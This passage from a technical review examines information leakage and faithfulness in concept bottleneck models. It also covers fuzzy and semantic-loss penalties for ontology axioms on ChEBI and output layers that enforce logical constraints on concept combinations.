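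A low value on their measure also does not rule out leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. The measure covers the withheld properties, which did not include the label.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses measures derived from Parisini and colleagues' work that do include the label. Concept-task leakage compares a predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

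CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label. Suppose the garment dataset also contains trousers, which score 0.02 for "top", and that all four garments are equally common. H(y) is then 2 bits. The true value of "top" removes 0.81 bits, because it separates trousers from the rest, but the score removes all 2. The concept-task leakage is therefore (2 − 0.81)/2, or about 0.59. Inter-concept leakage uses the same subtraction for a pair of concepts, taking the information that the two predictions share minus the information that the two true concepts share.

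The model introduced in that paper, f-CBM, includes an estimate of concept-task leakage in its training loss. In one test, it sorted news articles with pictures into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" took clearly different values for food, music and technology articles, although the concept should hardly matter to any of them. Later, the three sets of values had nearly merged. Adding the leakage loss reduced concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and label accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it directly.

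f-CBM did not have the lowest leakage in every test. On 15 of the CUB species, with the larger of two underlying networks, its concept-task leakage was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for an independently trained model. The independent model, though, was right about 72% of the birds and f-CBM about 85%.

Both measures also use the concept labels as ground truth. A bird model that identified the species and then output CUB's concept labels for that species would therefore have zero leakage on both measures, even if its predictions did not depend on the wings or the bill in the image.

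### Where accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated that possibility in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). They compared the original annotations of individual photographs with the majority-vote labels that most studies use. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A concept predictor that correctly reported what is visible in each photograph would therefore score about 82% on the majority-vote labels, while standard models score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the extra accuracy comes from recognising the species.

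Classifiers trained to name the species from the annotators' yes-or-no answers alone were right at most 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The concepts may support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy and a network may also pick up differences of degree that yes-or-no answers omit. But the gap makes it unlikely that the 112 concepts account for most of the reported accuracy.

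To find where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the picture each concept score could use. They trained networks on the concepts only, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting scores. Species accuracy was 72% when the network could use the whole picture, 43% when each score had to come from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and 16% with 9 × 9 patches. Some of this drop is a loss of legitimate evidence, since concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90% and 76%. Training the 33-pixel network on concepts and species labels together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

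Even when restricted to small image patches, the network trained on species-level labels often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. The head is a good clue to the species, and under those labels the species determines every concept. Training on annotations of individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head.

The audit also covered concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers but show the user a single score for it. When trained on species-level labels, such a model identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, while a linear classifier given only the displayed scores reached 69.7%. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user reading the scores would have seen almost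 no sign of what changed the prediction.

Bottlenecks fitted to a finished network hardly need meaningful concepts, as Tapli and colleagues found with random strings of letters. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, concepts from commonly used lists did only slightly better than the same number of random sums. Here too, the label predictor can undo the concept layer. In an idealised case, this takes only as many random sums as there are independent ways the activity varies, which can be far fewer than the number of values in the network's layer.

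The same paper tested concepts learned from abstract patterns, then applied to pictures of simple objects. The concept predictor was correct on 98% of the patterns but only 77% of the pictures. As with CLIP's labels, the label predictor made up for the errors and reached 100% accuracy, while the correct rule reached 21%. The paper notes that this kind of poor grounding can occur without leakage. A "top" output that fires for some trousers is badly grounded even if its exact value carries no further information.

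### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make many concept models useless in practice, because concept lists are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise a reptile, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If the label predictor receives only what the listed concepts convey, the missing concepts limit its accuracy.

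He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the leaked information to cover everything relevant to the label that the concepts miss. Localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting it. To encourage both, he adds a training loss that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value.

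One bird model has 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 numbers that no concept label constrains. It identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the side channel. The two models detected concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the model with the side channel more.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as in two models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as a non-leaky one does, and that critics have not defined the sense in which it is less interpretable.

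In October 2026, he and several co-authors narrowed this defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). They still regard leakage as useful when concepts are incomplete, but prove that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. Even if a model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, a correction can increase its error by any amount. For example, a side channel might learn to compensate for a concept that the model often gets wrong. If a user then corrects the concept, the side channel still compensates for a mistake that is no longer there.

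Espinosa Zarlenga's loss prepares a model for having every concept corrected, but users are also unlikely to correct them all. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With his loss, correcting all the concepts reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the sequences passed through a state that was worse than making no correction. Adding a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this share to 51.4% and kept label accuracy near 78%. The harm was usually small, but a user who stops after two or three corrections cannot tell whether the model is in one of the worse states.

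Critics and defenders of leakage agree on much of the evidence. Almudévar and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when they remove leakage from a model with incomplete concepts, and take this as a sign that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the same loss unacceptable. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

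The deeper disagreement is over whether a concept explanation should explain why a bird belongs to its species or how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is preferable. This holds for explaining the bird's species, but not for explaining the model's calculation. The model without a side channel computes its answer, right or wrong, entirely from its 22 concept scores, so a user can follow every step. The model with the side channel is about 26 percentage points more accurate, but its concepts cannot account for that gain. His results support using such a model when people mainly want to correct it, but its concepts still do not fully and faithfully explain its predictions.

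### Axioms on thresholded concepts

Axioms restrict which concepts a model can predict together, but a model can satisfy them and still leak information through its concept scores. Suppose the designer of the garment model adds the concept "trousers" and the axiom Top ⊓ Trousers ⊑ ⊥, which states that nothing is both. A program checks the axiom by converting each score to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 for "top", so all three become yes, and all three are correctly marked no for "trousers". The axiom holds in each case, but the label predictor still receives the original scores and can use them to tell the garments apart.

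More axioms of this kind would not help, because the three garments have identical yes-or-no values and so satisfy exactly the same such axioms. A soft constraint that uses the scores themselves can fail in the same way. If the "trousers" score is zero for every top, the probability of breaking the axiom is zero whether the "top" score is 0.6 or 0.99.

A designer could instead pass only the thresholded values to the label predictor. All three garments would then arrive as a 1, and the model could only guess among them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Models that used scores reached high accuracy through leaked information. Thresholding closed the leak without any axioms, bringing accuracy down to about 0.5, as it should.

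Parisini and colleagues go further and argue that a bottleneck with separately trained, thresholded concepts by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues had already doubted that any form of concept representation would prevent leakage, and the bird audit supports them. In a jointly trained CBM with species-level labels, a linear classifier identified 69.0% of the species from the scores and 68.5% from the 112 yes-or-no answers left after thresholding. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the model on annotations of individual photographs, its thresholded predictions still identified 52% of the species, compared with 37.5% from the annotators' own answers.

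The garment model could leak in this way if it had a second concept, "striped". Suppose it outputs yes for every shirt and no for every T-shirt and pullover, whatever their actual pattern. The label predictor can then identify the shirts from yes-or-no values alone. Making concepts mutually exclusive or cutting links between concepts and labels, as the CREAM bottleneck does, can limit this kind of encoding. The axiom about tops and trousers doesn't prevent it, because it permits both striped and plain tops. Detecting this leak would require pictures that someone has checked for stripes.

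## Penalising broken axioms in the ChEBI chemical ontology

The garment model needed only one axiom, but a working ontology can contain tens of thousands. The ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) ontology sorts molecules into classes, from broad ones such as "organic molecular entity" to narrow ones such as "primary alcohol". In *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification*, Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict these classes, using soft constraints to penalise scores that broke a subsumption or disjointness axiom.

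This network reads a molecule and scores all the ontology classes side by side, so it does not calculate the score for "primary alcohol" from the score for "alcohol". It is not a concept bottleneck model, because the class scores are its final outputs and no label predictor uses them.

Scharffe had already tested a penalty for disjointness alone in 2017, in *Class disjointness constraints as specific objective functions in neural network classifiers*. He wanted to label footage from police body cameras, but his network could detect a pedestrian stop and a pursuit at the same moment, although his ontology declares them disjoint. He added a loss that passes the scores of disjoint classes through a softmax. Because the footage was confidential, he reported results on artificial data with five disjoint classes and 50 other classes. Accuracy on the disjoint classes rose by 15 to 35 percentage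 points, with smaller gains on larger datasets. The network still broke the axiom occasionally. The added loss also used the correct labels, so some of the gain may have come from its being better suited to picking one class out of five.

### From an axiom to a number

A prediction breaks the subsumption axiom A ⊑ B if it says yes to A and no to B. With scores a and b between 0 and 1, the standard penalty of Flügel and colleagues is

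a × (1 − b).

Ethanol, for example, is a primary alcohol and therefore an alcohol. If the network gives it 0.8 for "primary alcohol" and 0.3 for "alcohol", the penalty is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. A prediction breaks a disjointness axiom if it puts a molecule in two disjoint classes, so the penalty for scores c and d is c × d. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.54.

These formulas come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. Multiplying two statements' degrees of truth is one of several ways to calculate "and". Flügel and colleagues also tried the Łukasiewicz version, which adds the degrees, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. The subsumption penalty then becomes max(a − b, 0) and the disjointness penalty max(c + d − 1, 0). Each of the two example predictions would receive a penalty of 0.5.

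The full training loss is

label loss + 0.01 × (sum of subsumption penalties) + 100 × (sum of disjointness penalties).

In preliminary runs, the subsumption penalties were several orders of magnitude larger than the disjointness penalties, and the weights compensate for this. With the product formula, the ethanol prediction adds 0.0056 to the loss, while the disjointness violation adds 54.

A network can repair a broken subsumption axiom in two ways. For ethanol, it can correctly raise the score for "alcohol" or wrongly lower the score for "primary alcohol". Under the product formula, raising "alcohol" by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.008, and lowering "primary alcohol" by 0.01 reduces it by almost as much, 0.007. Narrow classes have few examples, so never predicting them adds little to the label loss and avoids many violations.

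Flügel and colleagues therefore designed a balanced penalty, which in its tested form is

(√(a + 0.01) − 0.1) / (√1.01 − 0.1) × (1 − b)².

For ethanol this gives 0.88 × 0.49, or about 0.43. Raising "alcohol" by 0.01 now reduces the penalty by about 0.012, while lowering "primary alcohol" by the same amount reduces it by only 0.003.

### Violations and accuracy on ChEBI

Flügel and colleagues used a version of ChEBI that gives a chemical structure for about 185,000 of its entries, written as a SMILES string (a line of text in which ethanol is CCO). They used these entries as the molecules and the 997 classes that contain at least 100 of them as the labels. The labels are linked by 19,308 subsumption relations, including indirect ones, and 31,416 disjointness relations, including those that subclasses inherit. The researchers trained an ELECTRA language model, which takes SMILES strings as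 input, three times with each version of the penalty and three times without any.

A subsumption violation occurs when the network scores a subclass above 0.5 but does not score its superclass above 0.5. The table gives violations per 100,000 cases in which the network predicted the subclass. Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all classes, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

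| Penalty | Subsumption violations per 100,000 | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 0.913 | 0.653 |
| Product | 3.2 | 0.907 | 0.593 |
| Balanced product | 3.7 | 0.913 | 0.643 |
| Product, with extra unlabelled molecules | 5.9 | 0.898 | 0.501 |
| Łukasiewicz | 2.1 | 0.869 | 0.394 |
| Semantic loss | 3.6 | 0.906 | 0.579 |

Without a penalty, the network broke subsumption axioms about 13,000 times on the test molecules. Adding one reduced this to between 81 and 247 times on average, depending on the version of the penalty. Every version also cut disjointness violations from an average of 171 to zero, though these were already rare, and the 171 counts each offending pair twice. Even without a penalty, the network was consistent in 99.7% of the subsumption cases, because it had learned most of the hierarchy from the labels alone.

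Greater consistency did not make the classifications more accurate. Most versions lost a little micro-F1 and much more macro-F1, which suggests that performance fell most on the rare classes. The balanced penalty avoided most of this loss. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 over three runs, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 without a penalty, so the difference between their averages may be due to chance. The Łukasiewicz scores are harder to interpret because training became unstable after about 50 of the planned 200 passes through the data, and Flügel and colleagues reported the best results from before that point. The other penalised networks had similar scores at that stage.

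### Hazardous chemicals outside ChEBI

Flügel and colleagues also tested the networks on hazardous chemicals from PubChem, a much larger database, after removing every molecule that appeared in their ChEBI data. For the networks without a penalty, the rate of subsumption violations was roughly double the rate on ChEBI, at 670 per 100,000, although it ranged from 150 to 1,200 between runs. Most penalised networks had rates similar to or slightly higher than on ChEBI.

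The network trained with extra unlabelled molecules had the fewest violations here, about one per 100,000. For this version, Flügel and colleagues picked 200,000 varied molecules from another part of PubChem. Because these molecules had no ChEBI labels, the network learned from them only through the penalties for broken axioms.

The hazardous chemicals had no ChEBI labels either, so the test measured only consistency. A network could have passed by predicting very few classes, but the penalised networks do not seem to have done this. On PubChem, the networks with the product penalty predicted an average of 9.4 classes per molecule, compared with 8.1 without a penalty. Flügel and colleagues suggest that some of the additional predictions may be consistent but wrong. The only accuracy figures for the network with the extra molecules come from ChEBI, where its macro-F1 was 0.50, well below the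 ordinary network's 0.65.

### Deriving the semantic loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the semantic loss in the table. This loss applies to any rule that combines yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not", and it measures how unlikely the predicted concepts are to satisfy the rule.

The derivation can start from a rule that requires only concept A to be true. This rule is equivalent to a label, so its loss should be the usual −log p, where p is the predicted probability of A. If a rule requires A to be true and B to be false, the losses add up to −log p − log(1 − q), which equals −log(p(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability of B. The product p(1 − q) is the probability that A is true and B is false if the two concepts are independent given the input.

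Most rules allow several combinations. Only one of them can occur at a time, so their probabilities add up:

semantic loss = −log (total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule).

The loss is zero when the allowed combinations have all the probability, and it grows without limit as their total probability approaches zero. In the four-concept bird ontology, the independent scores gave the six allowed assignments a probability of 0.48, so the semantic loss would be about 0.7, using natural logarithms. For the subsumption axiom A ⊑ B, the only forbidden combination has probability a(1 − b), so the loss is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)). The ethanol prediction has a loss of −ln 0.44, or about 0.82.

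Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, no other function meets a short list of requirements. One requirement is that making a rule stricter never lowers its loss. It follows that two ways of writing the same rule always have the same loss, which is not true of fuzzy penalties. For example, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if A has a score of 0.8, the product version of fuzzy logic gives "A and A" a score of 0.64.

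### Confidence where the evidence is even

Suppose a rule says that exactly one of A and B is true, and a network gives them independent probabilities p and q. Two combinations satisfy the rule: A without B, and B without A. Their total probability is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The remaining probability, that both or neither are true, is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Neither term can be negative, so the probability that the constraint is satisfied reaches 1 only if both terms are zero. The first term is zero if p or q is 0, and the second if p or q is 1. The semantic loss is therefore zero only when (p, q) is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

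If the evidence is even, the sensible prediction is 0.5 for each concept. This gives a 0.5 probability that the axiom is satisfied and a loss of 0.69. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the probability to 0.82 and cut the loss to 0.20, even if nothing in the input favours A. The penalty therefore rewards a confident choice whether or not there is evidence for it. The gradient is zero at (0.5, 0.5), but at (0.51, 0.49) it already pushes the two scores apart, so a small chance difference in the network's starting weights can decide which concept gets the high score.

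The problem arises because two independent scores cannot satisfy the rule with certainty and still express complete doubt about which concept is true. A network that assigned probabilities to whole combinations could do both by giving 0.5 to "A without B" and 0.5 to "B without A".

In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Independent scores have zero semantic loss only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee that the rule holds. For example, if a traffic light can't be red and green at once, the network must give at least one of the two colours a score of 0. If exactly one of them must be on, the two solutions are also isolated from each other, so a network that has settled on the wrong one must pass through higher losses to reach the other.

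Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that van Krieken and colleagues trained only on examples that satisfy the rule. When Faronius and Dos Martires added examples that break it, with both lights on, a network with independent scores learned to recognise each light almost perfectly without labels for the individual lights. They also argue that the criticism of independent scores does not apply to a semantic loss added to an ordinary label loss.

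The reply came in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues. In the traffic-light task, an example that breaks the rule reveals the state of both lights, so little ambiguity remains. The paper therefore used pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, labelled only by whether the two digits differed. The network learned to predict the label in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which is a reasoning shortcut. Training on the labels could not expose the swap, because swapping the digits doesn't change whether they differ. A network that scored each digit independently could not represent uncertainty about the swap without predicting the labels less well. A network that scored the four combinations jointly, trained with a loss that favours spreading probability evenly, predicted the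 label correctly and assigned probability to both readings.

How far labels protect a network depends on the weight of the penalty. Suppose half the pictures in a group are labelled A and half B, and the network cannot tell them apart. It minimises the usual logarithmic loss for both outputs plus w times the semantic loss for "exactly one". For any w up to 1, the total loss is lowest when both scores are 0.5. With w = 2, it is lowest when one score is 0.79 and the other 0.21. Faronius and Dos Martires are therefore right about lightly weighted penalties on labelled data, but an unlabelled picture has no label loss to keep the scores at 0.5.

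Flügel and colleagues rejected the probabilistic approach partly because it assumes that classes are independent, which is unrealistic when the axioms state how classes depend on one another. Yet their product penalty a(1 − b) is the probability of a violation if A and B are independent. Scores of 0.4 for "primary alcohol" and 0.6 for "alcohol" are reasonable for a molecule the network is unsure about, but the penalty is 0.16. The Łukasiewicz penalty for these scores is zero, because it penalises a subsumption only when the subclass scores higher than its superclass. It is also zero when two disjoint classes each score 0.5. In this respect it treats uncertainty better, although its training is unstable.

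Pressure towards confidence helps when each input has a clear answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, and applying the "exactly one" rule to the unlabelled ones as well raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule contained no information about the digits' appearance, but it pushed the network to assign every unlabelled picture to some class, and the few labels were enough to make most of those choices right. When all the training pictures were labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

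### Valid predictions and correct predictions

Xu and colleagues also tested two rules that are harder to satisfy. In the first task, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid, and the rule required its marks to form a path between the correct endpoints. In the second, it had to rank four types of sushi by a person's preferences, and the rule required a valid ranking with one type in each position.

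| Task | Satisfies the rule, without → with semantic loss | Entirely correct, without → with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% → 69.9% | 5.6% → 28.5% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% → 55.3% | 1.0% → 13.6% |

The semantic loss produced many more correct answers, but it increased the number of valid but wrong answers even more. The share of valid paths that were correct fell from about 80% to about 41%, and the share of valid sushi rankings that were correct fell from about 37% to 25%. Once training targets a rule, satisfying that rule is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The accuracy of the individual marks also fell slightly in both tasks.

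The penalties reduced subsumption violations on ChEBI by a factor of 50 to 150, while agreement with the labels stayed the same or fell. Here too, a network's consistency with the axioms does not show that its concepts are grounded. The F1 scores are better evidence, but they depend on labels that may be wrong. *ChemLog* (2025), which classifies peptides using logical definitions, found gaps and errors in ChEBI's entries. ChEBI had listed Leu-Gly-Pro, a chain of three amino acids, as a dipeptide, which has two. ChEBI's developers have since corrected the entry. A network that reproduced the original mistake and also predicted every superclass of "dipeptide" would break no subsumption axiom. If ChEBI fails to list a molecule under a class it belongs to, training also treats the molecule as a counterexample to that class.

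The counts are even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Flügel and colleagues considered correcting the outputs after training, for instance by keeping only the highest score among disjoint classes. They preferred a penalty because later uses, such as predicting chemical properties, need a network that has learned the ontology's structure. That aim is reasonable, and the low violation rate on unfamiliar molecules suggests that the network learned more than a list of corrections for its training data. But correcting the outputs after training could also bring the count to zero without changing the network itself. To find out whether the penalty changed how the network represents molecules, researchers would have to examine its internal activity or test it on those later uses.

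The network also does not explain any of its classifications. Its prediction that ethanol is an alcohol, for example, does not explain why it called ethanol a primary alcohol, because it calculated both scores from the SMILES string. In *HyDI* (September 2026), Flügel and Mossakowski took a different approach to explanation, replacing the network with logical rules for 314 of the 825 narrowest classes in a newer ChEBI dataset. A program learned these rules from examples of molecules, and a rule replaced the network only if it did at least as well on validation data. They trained the network for the remaining classes with an ordinary label loss and no penalty for broken axioms.

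One rule classifies a molecule as a pyrazole if it is a diazole and has two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. The system highlights the two atoms that satisfy the rule. This part of the explanation is faithful because the rule itself is used to make the decision. However, the network predicts whether the molecule is a diazole, and the system marks that condition as "not verified" in the explanation. Flügel and Mossakowski acknowledge that the rules don't explain how the network works internally.

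## Allowing only the concept combinations that the rules permit

The penalties on ChEBI made broken axioms rare but did not rule them out. Ruling them out requires an output layer that always gives forbidden combinations of concepts a probability of zero. Separate sigmoids can't do this, so the layer has to assign probabilities to whole combinations.

### Probabilities for whole combinations

In *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2024) start by listing every combination the rules allow. The bird ontology allows six. Each becomes a row of zeros and ones in the order Bird, Fish, Swims, Waterbird, so (1, 0, 0, 0) stands for a bird that does not swim and (1, 0, 1, 1) for a waterbird. The network computes one raw score for each row, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The ten forbidden combinations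 have no output, so they cannot receive any probability.

Suppose a picture shows a blurred animal on a lake, and the network divides the probability among three combinations:

| Combination | Probability | Bird | Fish | Swims | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims only | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird, Swims and Waterbird | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal probability | | 0.65 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

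The marginal probability of a concept is the total probability of the combinations that include it. For Bird, this is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.

Each row of zeros and ones is a point in four-dimensional space. The weighted averages of the six allowed points fill a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners, or vertices, are those six points. The marginals (0.65, 0, 0.55, 0.20) are one such average. Independent sigmoids could output 0.9 for both Bird and Fish, which is outside the polytope because those two marginals sum to at most 1 in any weighted average of the six points.

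Konstantinov and Utkin train the network by comparing its marginals with the concept labels, skipping any concept that is unlabelled for a given input. The rules can make up for some of the missing labels. In a test on artificial points in a square, they withheld the final label entirely and supplied a rule that it equals 2 whenever two other concepts both equal 2. The network learned to predict the final label using this rule and the other concepts' labels. The rule doesn't determine the final label where its condition fails, but an "if and only if" version determines it at every point.

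Their other test used 5,000 handwritten digits in white or blue. The label depended on the colour and on whether the digit was odd or even, and the network received the exact rule that generated the label. When few pictures had labels, this network did better than one that scored each concept separately. When half of them had labels, the two did about equally well. The test therefore measures how much a complete and correct rule helps when labels are scarce, but experts' rules are seldom complete and correct.

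Konstantinov and Utkin distinguish their model from a concept bottleneck model. They treat the final label as one more concept, and the network scores each combination of concepts directly from the picture. The layer's only combination that contains Waterbird also contains Bird and Swims, so any output that includes Waterbird includes all three. But the network does not derive Waterbird from the other two. The explanation "a waterbird, because it is a bird and it swims" therefore states the definition correctly but does not describe how the network reached its answer.

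### From probabilities to yes or no

A user often wants a yes or no for each concept. For the animal on the lake, thresholding the marginals at 0.5 gives yes for Bird (0.65) and Swims (0.55) but no for Waterbird (0.20). A bird that swims but is not a waterbird breaks the definition, and the network gave that combination zero probability. Bird passes the threshold mainly because of the probability of "Bird only", and Swims mainly because of that of "Swims only".

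Subsumption and disjointness axioms between two named concepts still hold after thresholding. Every allowed combination with Waterbird also contains Bird, so the marginal of Waterbird never exceeds that of Bird, and Waterbird can't pass the threshold unless Bird does too. Bird and Fish never occur together, so their marginals add up to at most 1 and can't both exceed 0.5.

The definition of Waterbird forbids the case where Bird and Swims are true but Waterbird is false, so in every allowed combination Bird is false, Swims is false or Waterbird is true. The probabilities of these three possibilities must therefore add up to at least 1. Here they are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, which add up to exactly 1. Because each is below 0.5, thresholding sets Bird and Swims to true and Waterbird to false, which is the forbidden case.

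The designer can instead output the most probable combination, "Bird only", which is always an allowed one. This choice has a price:

| Answer | Allowed | Chance that all four values are right | Expected number of right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded marginals (Bird and Swims) | no | 0 | 3.0 |
| Most probable combination (Bird only) | yes | 0.45 | 2.9 |

Thresholding gets more individual values right on average, but in this case it cannot get the whole description right. An ecologist who only wants to count swimming animals would do better with the marginal for Swims, since the most probable combination records the animal as not swimming. Someone filling a database that must stay consistent needs the most probable combination, even though it is probably wrong.

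Another option is to repair a forbidden answer after the network has produced it. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) defines a repair as the nearest answer that satisfies the rules, which for yes-or-no outputs means changing as few values as possible. The thresholded answer for the lake picture can be repaired in three ways, by removing Bird, removing Swims or adding Waterbird. Each changes one value, so all three are equally near, even though the resulting combinations have probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 respectively.

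On artificially generated tasks, exact repairs by a constraint solver worked better than layers that correct the output approximately. But a sequential model, which predicts outputs one after another, was the most accurate on the yes-or-no tasks. It broke almost none of the rules, even though it was not given them. Buleshnyi and colleagues conclude that an expressive model can sometimes learn the constraints from data. Such a model is not guaranteed to follow the rules on a new input, but its results weaken the case for a hard constraint when plenty of examples that follow the rules are available.

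### When the list becomes too long

Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and the network needs a separate output for each one that the rules allow. Konstantinov and Utkin therefore also describe the polytope by its faces. They first rewrite the rules as clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or that". Each clause then gives an inequality. For example, "not Bird, or not Swims, or Waterbird" becomes

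(1 − b) + (1 − s) + w ≥ 1,

where b, s and w are the marginals of Bird, Swims and Waterbird. The layer then produces marginals that satisfy all the inequalities, without listing the corners. This is practical when a few clauses allow a very large number of combinations.

Konstantinov and Utkin claim that any marginals satisfying these inequalities correspond to some distribution over allowed combinations. This is true for a single clause and for the bird ontology, but not for every set of clauses. If the rules are "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", marginals of 0.5 for all three concepts satisfy every inequality. However, the rules together require at least two of the concepts to be true, so the marginals of any distribution over allowed combinations must add up to at least 2, and these add up to 1.5. The version based on inequalities therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the version based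 on corners.

### Writing the rules as a circuit

A circuit avoids the long list by letting many combinations share the same parts. It is a network of simple arithmetic units, in which product units multiply their inputs, corresponding to "and", and sum units add them, corresponding to "or". One circuit for the bird ontology is

Bird × not-Fish × (Swims × Waterbird + not-Swims × not-Waterbird)
\+ not-Bird × not-Waterbird × (Fish + not-Fish) × (Swims + not-Swims).

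The first line covers the two allowed combinations with a bird, and the second covers the four without one. If true inputs are set to 1 and false inputs to 0, the circuit outputs 1 for an allowed combination and 0 for a forbidden one.

The same circuit can process probabilities. With independent scores of 0.9 for Bird, 0.2 for Fish, 0.8 for Swims and 0.7 for Waterbird, the first line gives 0.9 × 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.45. The second gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.03. Their total is about 0.48, the same as adding up the probabilities of the six allowed combinations one by one.

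This works because the circuit has three structural properties. They are easiest to see if we set every input to 1, which makes the circuit count the allowed combinations. The first line then gives 2 and the second gives 4.

- Decomposability means that the inputs of a product unit have no concepts in common. A circuit that multiplied Bird by not-Bird would count a combination that can't exist.
- Smoothness means that all inputs of a sum unit involve the same concepts. This is why the second line contains the apparently useless (Fish + not-Fish) and (Swims + not-Swims). Without them, the line would give 1 instead of 4.
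- Determinism means that no combination makes more than one input of a sum unit nonzero. The two lines require Bird and not-Bird, so the circuit never counts a combination twice.

These properties let a program calculate a total probability or a marginal in time proportional to the size of the circuit, which may be far smaller than the number of combinations. The program can also find the most probable combination by replacing each sum with a maximum and then tracing back which input gave each maximum. Computer scientists call this task "most probable explanation", where "explanation" means the likeliest set of values, not an account of how the network arrived at them.

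### The semantic probabilistic layer

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use circuits to build an output layer that can replace the sigmoids of almost any classifier. For an input x and a combination of concepts y, it calculates

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the probability the network gives the combination before the rules are applied. The factor c is 1 if the rules allow the combination and 0 if they forbid it. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the independent scores above, the combination of Bird, Swims and Waterbird starts at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.40. Dividing by Z, which is about 0.48, raises it to 0.85.

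In a second version, the neural network supplies the weights for the sum units of the rule circuit, and each unit's weights add up to 1. For the lake picture, the top sum unit might give a weight of 0.65 to the line with a bird and 0.35 to the line without one. In the line with a bird, Swims × Waterbird receives a weight of 0.31 and the alternative 0.69. In the line without a bird, not-Fish and Swims each receive a weight of 1. Multiplying the weights along each path reproduces the earlier probabilities: 0.65 × 0.31 is about 0.20, 0.65 × 0.69 is about 0.45, and 0.35 × 1 × 1 is 0.35. Taking maxima instead of sums selects the path with probability 0.45, which gives yes for Bird and no for everything else.

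Training minimises −log p(y | x) for the correct combination. This raises its probability and lowers the total probability of the other allowed combinations, because the forbidden ones already have probability zero.

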